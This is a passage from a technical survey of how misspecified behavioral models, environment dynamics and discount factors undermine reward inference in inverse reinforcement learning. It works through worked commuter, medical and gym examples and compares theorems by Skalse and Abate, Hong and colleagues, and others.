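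Skalse and Abate found that, with distance measured by STARC, a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy model is ε-robust if and only if the demonstrator always behaves as the model would predict for someone whose reward is within ε of the true one. Apart from changes that preserve the policy order, that reward can differ from the true one by up to sin(2 arcsin ε) times the length of the true reward's canonical form, or about 20% of that length for ε = 0.1. The tolerance is therefore proportional to how much the demonstrator cares about the outcome, so it is tiny for someone who is nearly indifferent.

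This description is complete but hard to apply to a real person, so they also asked the simpler question of whether the model is robust to all small errors. They call g a δ-perturbation of f if, for every reward function, the policies that f and g produce are at most δ apart. A model f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if it is ε-robust to misspecification with every δ-perturbation of f that produces only policies f could produce. This definition also covers the small error from estimating a policy from a limited number of observations.

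Skalse and Abate proved that a model f has this property if and only if it is ε/δ-separating, meaning that any two reward functions more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart. Suppose f is separating, and the learner infers R₁ when the true reward is R₂. The observed policy is then f(R₁), which is at most δ from f(R₂), so R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. If f is not separating, there are two rewards R₁ and R₂ that are more than ε apart but whose policies are at most δ apart. A demonstrator who swaps these two policies and follows f for every other reward is a δ-perturbation of f, and the learner mistakes each of the two rewards for the other.

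Their strongest negative result about perturbations follows from this. Under the STARC distance, no continuous behavioral model is ε/δ-separating for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward values cause only small changes in the policy. The Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous. The proof takes a reward function R that gives some policies a higher expected return than others, and multiplies it by a tiny positive number k. The rewards kR and −kR rank all policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, the maximum. But their values are almost the same, so a continuous model gives them almost the same policy.

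### Demonstrators who hardly care

A Boltzmann-rational commuter with β = 1 takes the fast train on 50.5% of mornings if the rewards for the fast and slow trains are +0.01 and −0.01, and on 49.5% if the rewards are swapped. A change of one percentage point in behavior therefore reverses the sign of the inferred rewards. Even with a perfect model, an estimate of the commuter's policy could easily be wrong by that much. The difference between 50.5% and 50% would reach two standard errors only after about 40,000 observed mornings.

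With rewards of (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), the rates are 88% and 12%. The STARC distance is again 1, but to infer the wrong order, the learner would have to see the commuter take the fast train less than half the time, a shift of 38 percentage points. That is too large to count as a small error in the model. After about seven mornings, the gap between 88% and 50% is already about two standard errors.

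Skalse and Abate concede that their proof shows a problem only for reward functions close to zero, and that real demonstrators may be unlikely to have such rewards and learners unlikely to infer them. This limitation matters even more than this example suggests, because the proof requires a demonstrator who is nearly indifferent among all the options. Suppose the rewards for the fast train, the bus and the slow train are (2, 1.01, 0.99). The commuter barely prefers the bus to the slow train, so a learner could easily put those two in the wrong order. But the STARC distance would then be only about 0.02, because the preference for the fast train is so much larger.

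Skalse and Abate show that considering only rewards of at least a certain size does not remove the problem if size means the ordinary length of the list of numbers, because potential shaping can make that length arbitrarily large. In the daily choice of train, shaping can add 10 to both rewards. The rewards (10.01, 9.99) and (9.99, 10.01) both have a length of about 14, yet they still give rates of 50.5% and 49.5%.

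A lower limit on the length of the canonical reward works better, because that length reflects how much the demonstrator's preferences differ between policies. But it isn't enough on its own. The rewards (20, 10, 0) and (20, 0, 10) are far from zero and have a STARC distance of 0.5, but with β = 1 a commuter with either reward takes the fast train on more than 99.99% of mornings, so the two policies differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Near-certain choices reveal almost nothing about the demonstrator's other preferences, for the same reason that c shrank when the range of possible gaps grew.

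If the canonical lengths of both the true and the inferred reward lie between two fixed positive numbers, the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models become separating. Within those limits, rewards at least ε apart always produce different policies. Because the models are continuous and the set of canonical rewards is closed and bounded, the difference between the policies has a positive minimum, δ, for each ε. Arbitrarily small perturbations can therefore no longer cause large errors in the inferred reward. But δ could be very small in a large problem, so this doesn't establish that the models are robust to errors of a realistic size.

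### Why the conclusions differ

The table applies both measures of error to the choice between the two trains. In each row, the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, and the commuter behaves somewhat differently than the model predicts.

| True rewards (fast, slow) | Predicted share of fast trains | Actual share | KL divergence | Inferred rewards | Squared error in the gap | STARC distance |
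|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, −0.01) | 50.5% | 49.5% | 0.0002 | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.0016 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 88% | 12% | 1.5 | (−1, 1) | 16 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 88% | 85% | 0.004 | (0.87, −0.87) | 0.07 | 0 |

All three rows satisfy the bound from Hong and colleagues, with 2/c = 44. The first row is also an example of the failure that Skalse and Abate describe. Its squared error is negligible because the commuter barely cares which train they take, but its STARC distance is large because the learner has the preference completely backwards. In the last row, the STARC distance is zero because the learner still prefers the right train, even though the squared error is not negligible.

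If the learner uses only the inferred reward, the STARC distance is the better measure of the error, because optimizing that reward in the first row means taking the slow train every day. If the learner has to weigh the preference against a fare, mistaking +0.01 for −0.01 will rarely change the decision, so the squared error is more informative.

Skalse and Abate object to the earlier work's use of squared distance, which can be small between rewards with opposite goals, and to its assumption of a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems violate. They also call strong log-concavity a "rather opaque condition that is left mostly unexamined", because Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it normally holds.

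Hong and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They suggest that future work should use better measures of reward similarity and treat ambiguity and model error together, and they warn that someone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it. They have only indirect evidence that natural biases satisfy the condition. In experiments with simulated biases and with data from ten people playing a computer game, the reward error fell as the model improved. This is consistent with the bound but doesn't test log-concavity itself. Since an ordinary navigation task also breaks the condition easily, the third criticism seems the most serious.

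The two analyses also differ in how many cases they cover. The bound from Hong and colleagues is an average over data sets, and it requires the model to be accurate only for the demonstrator's actual reward and in the states the demonstrator visits. The definition from Skalse and Abate covers every reward function and every nearby demonstrator, so a single bad pair of rewards makes a model fail, even if it works for almost all the others. They note that their framework also allows a less demanding standard, which involves choosing a set of rewards that very probably contains the true one, making the learner prefer rewards from that set, and proving robustness within it.

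The two negative theorems describe different failures. In the first, the spikes mislead a learner with limited data and continuous actions. In the second, Skalse and Abate assume finitely many actions and a learner that knows the demonstrator's whole policy. The learner fails because that policy contains almost no information about what the demonstrator wants. More data would reveal the spikes as extremely rare choices, but it would not help a learner whose model is wrong by one percentage point about an indifferent commuter.

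The theory of Bayesian inference, where the learner updates a whole probability distribution instead of choosing a single best estimate, has a similar split. Hong and colleagues cite a 2015 paper in which Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan showed that two similar models can lead to completely opposite conclusions. They also cite a 2020 paper in which Björn Sprungk showed that inference is stable if one measures the distance between models differently.

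Assumptions about the size of the demonstrator's reward don't resolve every disagreement between the two groups. Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the demonstrator's assumed transition dynamics or discount factor. Skalse and Abate proved that no such error is small enough to guarantee a small STARC distance. Those proofs, unlike their proof about perturbations, don't depend on rewards near zero.

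## Wrong assumptions about the environment and what the demonstrator knows

A learner's assumptions about the environment can be wrong in three ways. The learner may have the wrong transition dynamics, for instance from an old timetable that the commuter knows is out of date. Or the demonstrator may have the wrong dynamics. Hong and colleagues mention people who operate a robotic arm badly because they are unfamiliar with its controls, which can lead the robot to infer the wrong goal. Or both may understand the dynamics, but the demonstrator saw something that isn't in the data. If a commuter checks the departure board before choosing a train, and the learner has only a list of the trains taken, the commuter's choices will look erratic.

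### Rewards that cancel out

Suppose the fast train from South arrives at platform 1 or platform 2, and the learner assumes that each happens half the time. The commuter's reward is 2 either way. Now consider a second reward function that adds 1,000 for arriving at platform 1 and subtracts 1,000 for arriving at platform 2. Under the assumed odds these amounts cancel, so the change is an S′-redistribution, and the learner expects the same behavior from both rewards. But if the real odds are 51% to 49%, the amounts no longer cancel:

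0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20

Under the second reward function, the fast train is then worth 22 instead of 2. With the signs reversed, it is worth −18, so the slow train, worth 0, becomes the better choice.

The added term can be any size. If it is X at one platform and −X at the other, and the assumed probability of platform 1 is off by δ, the expected reward changes by 2δX. The term can therefore reverse the commuter's preference when X exceeds 1/δ, which is 100 for an error of one percentage point and a million for an error of one in a million.

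The same construction works for any two different probability distributions over next states. The distributions are linearly independent, so one can choose rewards that have any desired average under each. Therefore, one cannot infer anything about the expected reward of an action whose transition probabilities have changed from behavior under the original dynamics.

Skalse and Abate draw two conclusions about transfer, which means using a reward in an environment whose dynamics differ from those where the learner inferred it. Both apply to any behavioral model that redistribution doesn't affect, including the three standard ones and any other that computes actions from Q⋆. First, the learner can't be sure of getting the right optimal policies in the new environment. Second, whatever behavior the learner observes, some pairs of rewards that explain it have a STARC distance arbitrarily close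 to 1 under the new dynamics. Adding a very large multiple of the canceling term to one reward and subtracting it from the other produces such a pair, because the term outweighs everything else under the new dynamics and makes the two rewards nearly opposite. This construction works even if the dynamics differ for only one action in one state.

These conclusions hold even if the behavioral model is correct. A learner with a perfect model of the commuter and the old timetable could still infer a reward that fails under the new timetable. The second result compares two candidate rewards with each other, so it doesn't imply that the inferred reward will be the opposite of the true one. But if two candidates are nearly opposite, at least one must be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true reward.

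Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal chance, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these three moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1. If each function also gives the opposite amounts for moves to the left, they produce the same behavior on the slippery grid. On a grid that isn't slippery, every move is straight, so the agent goes right under the first function and left under the second. This example uses small rewards and a large change in the dynamics.

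### From ambiguity to robustness

The same ambiguity limits how robust any behavioral model can be to errors in the dynamics. Suppose an assumed model f is ε-robust to misspecification with the true process g, and two rewards R₁ and R₂ produce the same policy under g. By the definition of robustness, f must also produce that policy from some reward R₃. R₃ must be within ε of both R₁ and R₂, so R₁ and R₂ are at most 2ε apart. Therefore, if g produces the same policy from two rewards that are almost 1 apart, no assumed model is ε-robust to g for any ε below 0.5.

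Skalse and Abate use this to prove that the standard models aren't robust to any error in τ, however small. An error can lead the learner to infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies, and no bound below 0.5 on the STARC distance is guaranteed. The proof involves three sets of dynamics: those the learner assumes, those that produced the behavior, and those under which someone will use the reward. If the first two differ, the third must differ from at least one of them.

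When the commuter knows the real odds but the learner assumes the wrong ones, the learner can't distinguish between rewards whose differences cancel out under the assumed odds but not under the real ones. It may infer the reward that values the fast train at −18.

When the commuter is wrong, the behavior itself can lack information about the reward. Suppose platforms 1 and 2 are equally likely, but the commuter believes their probabilities are 51% and 49%. Adding 490 to the reward at platform 1 and subtracting 510 at platform 2 leaves the expected reward unchanged under this belief, so the commuter makes the same choices. However, the change lowers the actual average reward from the fast train by 10. No learner could detect this change from the choices, even if it knew exactly what the commuter believed.

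Few people care that much about platforms, but Skalse and Abate point out that no assumption about the true reward avoids the problem on its own, because every reward function has lookalikes of this kind. The learner's candidate rewards have to be restricted too. One option is to allow only rewards that depend on the state and the action, not the next state. Redistribution is then impossible, so the theorems about transfer no longer apply. The theorems about robustness may not apply either, because they rely on the transfer theorems.

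However, this restriction doesn't solve the problem when decisions have later consequences, because the canceling term can come one step later. Suppose walking off platform 1 gives a reward of −1,000 and walking off platform 2 gives a reward of 1,000. These rewards depend only on the state and the action, and under equal odds they still cancel when the commuter chooses a train. At 51% to 49%, they lower the value of the fast train by 0.9 × 20 = 18. Skalse and Abate note that potential shaping and redistribution can still change such rewards when combined, but redistribution alone can't. They also note that a Boltzmann-rational learner would get the right policy order only if, for every allowed reward, the error in τ affected behavior in the same way as a change in β.

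Limiting the size of the rewards helps more. If no platform can add or subtract more than 10, an error of one percentage point changes the expected reward by at most 0.2.

### Why a bound on policies is compatible with these results

Hong and colleagues do limit the size of rewards, and they reach a more favorable result. They assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the state and action. The demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model but computes values using false beliefs about the dynamics, while the learner assumes these beliefs are correct. The divergence between the demonstrator's actual policy and the one the learner assumes is then at most proportional to the error in the beliefs.

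A simple calculation shows why. For each action, add up the absolute errors in the believed probabilities of the next states, and let Δ be the largest such total. Let V be the largest value, positive or negative, that the demonstrator gives to any state. False beliefs about the next step change an action's value by at most γΔV. The same error can recur at every later step, so the total change is at most γΔV/(1 − γ). With the noise parameter α set to 1, this changes the logarithm of any action's probability by at most twice as much. The average divergence D therefore satisfies

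D ≤ 2γΔV / (1 − γ).

V is finite because the rewards are bounded. If the rewards could be arbitrarily large, a tiny Δ could change behavior drastically. Even with bounded rewards, this simple version of the bound can be loose. With γ = 0.9, Δ = 0.02 and V = 3, it allows a divergence of 1.08, which isn't far below the 1.5 in the earlier table for the commuter who reversed a clear preference. The bound still guarantees that the divergence goes to zero as the beliefs become accurate.

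This bound applies to behavior. A bound on the reward also requires Hong and colleagues' other assumptions of strong log-concavity and a single best-fitting reward. A canceling term violates both because changing its size does not change the policy. The learner can then predict the demonstrator's behavior almost perfectly and still infer a badly wrong reward.

A small error in the dynamics may therefore be fairly harmless if the reward consists of a few numbers with limited ranges, such as the penalties for a minute of travel and a minute of delay, because such a reward may be unable to include a canceling term. A neural network that assigns a separate reward to every transition can include these terms, so the same error may do more harm unless something in the network's training discourages them.

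### Allowing for mismatched dynamics and false beliefs

Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL needs algorithms designed to tolerate misspecification, and they cite one that Luca Viano and colleagues published in 2021. It extends maximum causal entropy IRL to cases where the demonstrator and the learner face different dynamics. During training, an opponent sometimes takes control of the learner's actions, so the learner has to find a policy that doesn't depend on the assumed dynamics being exactly right. Viano and colleagues also proved a bound on how much performance the learner loses, based on the distance between the two sets of dynamics. In their experiments, the algorithm performed more stably than the standard version. Neither the bound nor the experiments address whether the inferred reward is what the demonstrator wants.

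Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine took a different approach in 2018, for cases where the demonstrator is wrong about the dynamics of the environment. They inferred what people believed about the dynamics, reasoning that an action that looks like a mistake may be sensible given those beliefs. For example, someone who thinks a spacecraft responds slowly will brake too early, and a standard learner might conclude that they wanted to stop short of the landing pad.

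A learner can't usually infer both beliefs and goals from the same behavior, because an unusual belief and an unusual goal can explain the same action. Reddy and colleagues therefore learned people's beliefs from tasks in which the goal was already known, then used those beliefs to infer goals in other tasks. They found that this improved the inferences in simulations and in a test with 12 people. The method depends on people holding the same beliefs in both sets of tasks, which is less likely if they are still learning. Even when the learner knows someone's beliefs, it can't infer preferences that those beliefs prevent from affecting their choices, as the example of the mistaken commuter showed.

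In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how much an observer can predict about what an agent will do after something in its environment changes, if the observer knows the agent's goal but not its beliefs. The agent is an AI system that maximizes its expected utility according to its own causal model of the world. The observer sees the outcome and utility of every decision in one environment, before the change, and can assume that the agent predicts these correctly.

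Bellot and colleagues give an example in which an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Two in five patients have a certain blood pressure. In this group, treatment 1 always leads to a good outcome, and treatment 0 does so half the time. Suppose a second drug then gives every patient that blood pressure. Treatment 1 may no longer be the better choice, because the patients who had this blood pressure naturally may differ from the others in ways that affect how well the treatments work. Two causal models fit all the observations equally well. In one, treatment 1 would now succeed in 80% of patients and treatment 0 in 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would succeed in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. An observer can't tell which model the system believes, and so can't predict its choice.

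Bellot and colleagues also worked out exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In a simple case like this one, with two treatments and two outcomes, the observer can rule out treatment 0 if and only if

P₁(z, good) + P₀(z, bad) > 1

where P₁(z, good) is the share of patients on treatment 1 who have the blood pressure z and a good outcome, and P₀(z, bad) is the share of patients on treatment 0 who have that blood pressure and a bad outcome. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which isn't enough. If 90% of patients had already had this blood pressure, with the same success rates, the sum would have been 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35. Past behavior is thus a better guide when the new situation was already common. IRL faces a harder version of this problem, because the learner doesn't know the goal either.

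### Information that the data lack

The third kind of error can occur even if the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate and the learner knows the dynamics. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, who make up 25% of patients, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but nobody recorded blood pressure. A standard learner sees patients who look similar in the data receiving different treatments, and infers that B is better for everyone and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, it estimates that the reward for B is higher by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Optimizing this reward would give a quarter of the patients the wrong treatment.

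The data can't show whether the doctors made mistakes or knew something that the data leave out. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are experts who act nearly optimally, and ask how much missing information it would take to explain their decisions, without trying to reconstruct that information.

Their method gives each patient's history n a set of numbers zₙ, which adjusts the reward for that history:

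R(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ(k, a)

Here x is the data recorded about the patient at a given moment, such as vital signs, and R is a base reward that all patients share. Each μₖ is a reference point among the possible values of x. The weight κ is 1 at that point and falls toward 0 further away, so each adjustment applies mainly to similar observations. The method looks for the smallest total adjustment, Σ‖zₙ‖, that makes the recorded actions fit a near-optimal policy to a chosen degree. An adjustment counts once for the whole history, because a single missing fact can influence many decisions.

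The method first infers the base reward with maximum causal entropy IRL, leaving all adjustments at zero. It then fixes that reward and finds the adjustments needed to explain the remaining behavior. This order ensures that the adjustments explain only what the recorded data cannot.

In the blood pressure example, the base reward would still favor B for everyone. Benac and colleagues use a noise parameter of 0.3, so the gap between A and B in a single decision would be 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33. To make every patient's actual treatment 95% likely, the method would have to shift the gap by about 1.2 for those who received A, but by only about 0.55 for those who received B. The size of an adjustment therefore depends partly on how unusual the decision was and partly on the noise parameter, which Benac and colleagues keep fixed whenever they compare results.

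Tests of the method used simulated navigation tasks, a simulator of cancer treatment, and intensive care records. The adjustments grew in proportion to the amount of missing information, and removing unimportant features had little effect on them. They also separated cases according to the hidden facts behind the decisions. Researchers could judge from the adjustments whether a dataset is complete enough to use, or where they need to record more.

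The measurement depends on the assumption that the experts acted well. If a quarter of the doctors had in fact chosen the wrong treatment, the recorded data could look the same, and the method would count their mistakes as missing information. The method can also miss gaps in the data. If every patient in a dataset had low blood pressure, all of them would receive treatment A, and no adjustment would be necessary. The learner would then infer that A is the better treatment in general, with no sign that blood pressure affected the choice.

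## Wrong discount factors and time-inconsistent demonstrators

A learner also has to assume how much the demonstrator cares about later rewards. Most IRL algorithms assume exponential discounting with a known factor γ, but Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of people's discount rates vary widely. Researchers who train artificial agents tend to pick γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which value produced a given policy. There is also good evidence that people don't discount exponentially, in which case no value of γ is correct for them.

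### How a slightly wrong γ can ruin the inference

Potential shaping leaves behavior unchanged only under the γ that went into it. Suppose a learner assumes γ = 0.90 and gives North station a potential of 1,000. The leg from home to North then gains 900, and every train out of North loses 1,000. For a commuter with γ = 0.90 the two cancel, since 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. With γ = 0.91 they don't:

900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10

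In general, shaping that is harmless under γ₁ changes the return under γ₂ in two ways. It subtracts Φ of the starting state, which is the same for all policies, and it adds γ₂^(t−1)(γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s) for each visit to a state s at time t ≥ 1, where t = 0 is the start.

The northern route was worth about 1.8 in total, so a change of −10 makes it worth avoiding. A potential of −1,000 would instead make it very attractive. A more accurate γ doesn't remove the problem, because Φ can be arbitrarily large. If γ is off by only 0.0001, a potential of 100,000 has the same effect.

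Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen in any environment where, in at least one state, different actions lead to different probabilities of the next state. Otherwise, nobody has to choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later, so γ doesn't affect which policies are optimal. This is true of the daily choice of train at South when it is treated as a one-state problem. Their theorems cover every behavioral model that shaping doesn't affect, including the three standard ones.

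Two of the theorems concern transfer, where the learner uses the demonstrator's discount factor γ₁ but someone later uses the inferred reward with a different γ₂. The reward may then not give the right optimal policies. For any observed behavior, some pairs of rewards that explain it have a STARC distance arbitrarily close to 1 under γ₂. The other two theorems concern a learner that assumes γ₁ when the demonstrator uses γ₂. Such a learner can't guarantee the right optimal policies or any STARC distance below 0.5. This holds however close γ₁ and γ₂ are and whichever discount factor someone later uses with the reward.

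Considering only rewards that depend on the state and the action helped somewhat when the learner had the wrong dynamics, but it doesn't help here, because the 900 and the −1,000 already depend on nothing else. Allowing only rewards that depend on the state would exclude this example, since the 900 applies to only one of the two routes out of home. But such rewards couldn't express that the fast train is better than the slow one, because both leave from the same station. Skalse and Abate see restricting the candidate rewards as a possible way around their theorems, but note the difficulty of keeping the true reward among the candidates. Limiting the size of the potentials is more practical. If none can exceed 10, an error of 0.01 in γ changes the value of a visit by at most 0.1.

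As with the dynamics, Hong and colleagues have a bound that points the other way. For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator with bounded rewards, the average divergence D satisfies

D ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest size of a reward. Behavior therefore changes little if the error in γ is small enough, but "small enough" can be very small indeed. With two actions, rewards of up to 2 and factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound allows a divergence of 8.9, far more than the 1.5 for a commuter who reversed a clear preference. The actual divergence can be tiny. Someone with γ = 0.90 is indifferent between 1.8 now and 2 one step later. With γ = 0.91 and a noise parameter of 1, they choose the later reward 50.5% of the time, a divergence of about 0.00005.

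As with errors in the dynamics, this bound on behavior doesn't imply a bound on the error in the reward if the learner's reward function is flexible enough to include shaping. In Hong and colleagues' simulations with shortsighted demonstrators, the only unknown was one number, the reward for reaching a goal, so the learner couldn't add shaping terms.

### Finding out the discount factor

If the reward function is unrestricted, the learner can't identify γ from behavior in a single environment, because every γ fits the data equally well. Whatever γ it assumes, the learner can start from action values that fit the choices, subtract the discounted value of the next state, and treat the remainder as the reward.

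Economists ran into this problem in dynamic discrete choice, which shares its mathematics with maximum causal entropy IRL. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that choices alone don't determine the discount factor, but that adding an assumption linking certain states can. *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) uses an assumption that is easier to interpret, namely that something changes a person's future utility without changing their current utility.

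Suppose the commuter follows the maximum causal entropy model with α = 1 and γ = 0.9, and on some days a strike cancels the fast train from South, which the commuter learns before leaving home. They go north 62% of the time on normal days and 92% of the time on strike days, so the log odds of going south fall by 1.91. The strike doesn't affect the first leg, so the whole fall equals γ times the loss in the value of being at South.

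The learner can calculate that loss from the choices at South on normal days. In this model, the value of a state equals the value of any action minus the logarithm of that action's probability. On a normal day the commuter takes the slow train with probability 0.119, so being at South is worth −ln 0.119 = 2.13 more than taking the slow train, which is the only option during the strike. Dividing 1.91 by 2.13 gives γ = 0.9.

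Abbring and Daljord proved that an assumption of this kind always leads to an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. In the two-leg trip the equation has one solution. In longer problems the later values also depend on γ, and Abbring and Daljord show that, contrary to common intuition, the equation may then have several solutions, though only finitely many. They also show that the assumption restricts which choices are possible, so it can be tested against data. The assumption may well be false. If a strike also crowds the first train out of home, the learner will attribute the effect of that crowding on choices to the discount factor.

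### When a discount factor that is too low helps

For imitation, a wrong γ can even be an advantage. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an optimal demonstrator with discount factor γ₀ and a learner that fits a reward to N observed choices using a lower factor γ̂. They derived a bound on how much value the learner's policy loses compared with the demonstrator's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in any state is at most

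(2R_max / (1 − γ̂)²) · √(ln(|S||Π| / δ) / 2N) + R_max (γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

where |S| is the number of states and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal under γ̂. The first term is the cost of having little data, and it shrinks as γ̂ falls. The second is the cost of being shortsighted, and it grows as γ̂ falls. Some intermediate γ̂ should therefore do best.

The bound is too loose to determine which. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ₀ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100, but with γ̂ = 0.9 the second term alone is 90. Xu and colleagues' explanation, that a shorter horizon leaves fewer policies to choose from and so less room for overfitting, also needs some further limit on the rewards. They allow any reward function that has a single best immediate action in each state. Such a function can give a reward of 1 to the actions of any policy that picks one action per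 state, and 0 to all other actions. That policy is then optimal under every discount factor, including 0, so the number of possible policies doesn't depend on the horizon.

The experiments are more convincing. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of simulated grid task with γ₀ = 0.99. They held out a fifth of the demonstrations, tried 20 discount factors, and kept the one whose policy best matched the held-out choices. With two IRL algorithms, the best value was below 0.99 for every amount of data. For one of the algorithms, they also tracked the chosen value as the data grew, and found that it dropped sharply and then rose gradually.

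They scored each policy by the number of states in which it differed from the demonstrator's, and they always paired an inferred reward with the γ̂ that produced it. This pairing makes the result compatible with the theorems on transfer. A learner with too low a γ̂ has to exaggerate distant rewards to explain a patient demonstrator. The exaggeration is harmless as long as the same γ̂ scales those rewards down again, but it may do a lot of harm if someone plans with the inferred reward and γ = 0.99.

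### People whose preferences change with time

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites extensive behavioral research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically. This means a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how impatient the person is. The weight drops steeply at first and more slowly later. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone with k = 1 per day who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

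An exponential discounter never does this, because waiting a day multiplies the value of both options by the same number. Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that only exponential discounting has this property.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the consequences with a gym. A person can buy a membership or go home, and after buying it they can exercise or go home. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefit of having exercised 30, one step later. Going home has a reward of 0. With k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so at the start the whole plan is worth

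−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

and the person wants to buy the membership and exercise. Once they have bought it, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and they would rather go home.

A learner might see someone buy a gym membership and go home, and assume that this person is an optimal exponential discounter. Because the person didn't exercise, the learner infers that exercise and its benefit together are worth no more than going home, which is worth 0. Buying the membership must then have been worthwhile in itself. The learner concludes that the person doesn't want to exercise and likes paying for memberships, or at least doesn't mind. It reaches this conclusion for every discount factor γ, so adjusting γ doesn't help.

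### What each kind of inconsistent person reveals

Since the person at the start and the person at the gym disagree, it isn't obvious what optimal behavior would be. Skalse and Abate define three possibilities:

- A resolute person sticks to the preferences they had at the start, so they buy the membership and exercise.
- A naive person follows the plan that looks best at each moment, without foreseeing that they will abandon it. They buy the membership and go home.
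- A sophisticated person foresees what they will do later. They know they wouldn't exercise, so they don't buy the membership.

Under exponential discounting, all three are the same as ordinary optimality. Each has a noisy version modeled on Boltzmann rationality. The table shows these for the gym with k = 1 and β = 1.

| Demonstrator | Value of buying | Value of exercising for a member | Chance of buying | Chance that a member exercises | Other rewards with the same behavior (buying, exercising, benefit) |
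|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 1 | 2 | 73% | 88% | (−1, 24, −30) |
| Naive | 1 | −1 | 73% | 27% | (1, −1, 0) |
| Sophisticated | −1 | −1 | 27% | 27% | (−1, −1, 0) |

The last column lists rewards that no learner could tell apart from the true ones, (−1, −16, 30), even with the right model and unlimited data. The naive person, for example, may want to be fit but keep being put off by the effort, or may enjoy buying memberships and gain nothing from exercise. The two cases call for different advice. With γ = 0.9, the true rewards make buying and exercising worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, while under the rewards in the last column, not exercising is always better. The naive row also contains rewards that a learner would infer if it wrongly assumed exponential Boltzmann rationality, whatever γ it assumed.

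Skalse and Abate proved that the behavior of naive and sophisticated demonstrators determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. Unlike ordinary shaping, this form has no simple formula, and one has to compute it backwards from the end of the task. They have no equally exact result for resolute demonstrators, whose choices can depend on the time as well as the state.

They also proved that the problem in the gym example is typical. Their theorem covers all three kinds of demonstrator and any task that is sure to end and in which actions can change the chance of reaching some state before the end. For every reward function in such a task, another one produces the same behavior but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ, unless γ equals the demonstrator's weight for a delay of one step. That weight is 0.5 when k = 1, but even γ = 0.5 fails in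 some environments, because the later weights don't keep halving. However, the theorem only establishes that a misleading alternative exists, and a learner with reasonable prior expectations might rule it out.

In the gym example, knowing the price of membership is enough to infer the other rewards. Suppose the learner knows that buying has a reward of −1 and that the person is naive, with k = 1 and β = 1. Exercise and its benefit must then be worth 2 together from the start and −1 from the gym, and the only rewards that satisfy both are −16 for exercise and 30 for the benefit. The person's change of mind shows how they trade effort against benefit at two different distances in time. An exponential discounter values the combination consistently and so never reveals the two rewards separately. The inferred rewards aren't very sensitive to k, since a learner that assumes k = 0.9 infers −17.6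 and 31.5. A learner that wrongly assumed exponential discounting could also use the known price to detect its mistake, because an exponential Boltzmann-rational person who dislikes paying and usually doesn't exercise once they are a member would buy a membership less than half the time, while this person usually buys one.

### Inferring preferences from temptation

Evans and colleagues built a learner that allows for time inconsistency without assuming it. It starts with a prior over what a person likes, what they believe, how noisy their choices are, how strongly they discount, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or time-consistent. It then infers all of these jointly from the path the person takes to a place to eat.

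In their main example, the shortest way to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop. Each place has one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be tempting at close range even if the café is better overall. A naive person who prefers the café sets off towards it and gives in at the donut shop. The learner infers from this path that the person either chooses very erratically or is naive. If they are naive, they must value the café more than the donut, or they wouldn't have gone that way, but not by enough to resist the donut.

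A sophisticated person takes a longer route that avoids the shop. This detour is more ambiguous because it also leads towards a noodle shop that is closed. The person may have been avoiding the first shop, or may have wanted noodles without knowing that the noodle shop was closed. The learner keeps both explanations open until it has more data.

In another test, the same person ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once, the second time by way of the detour. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

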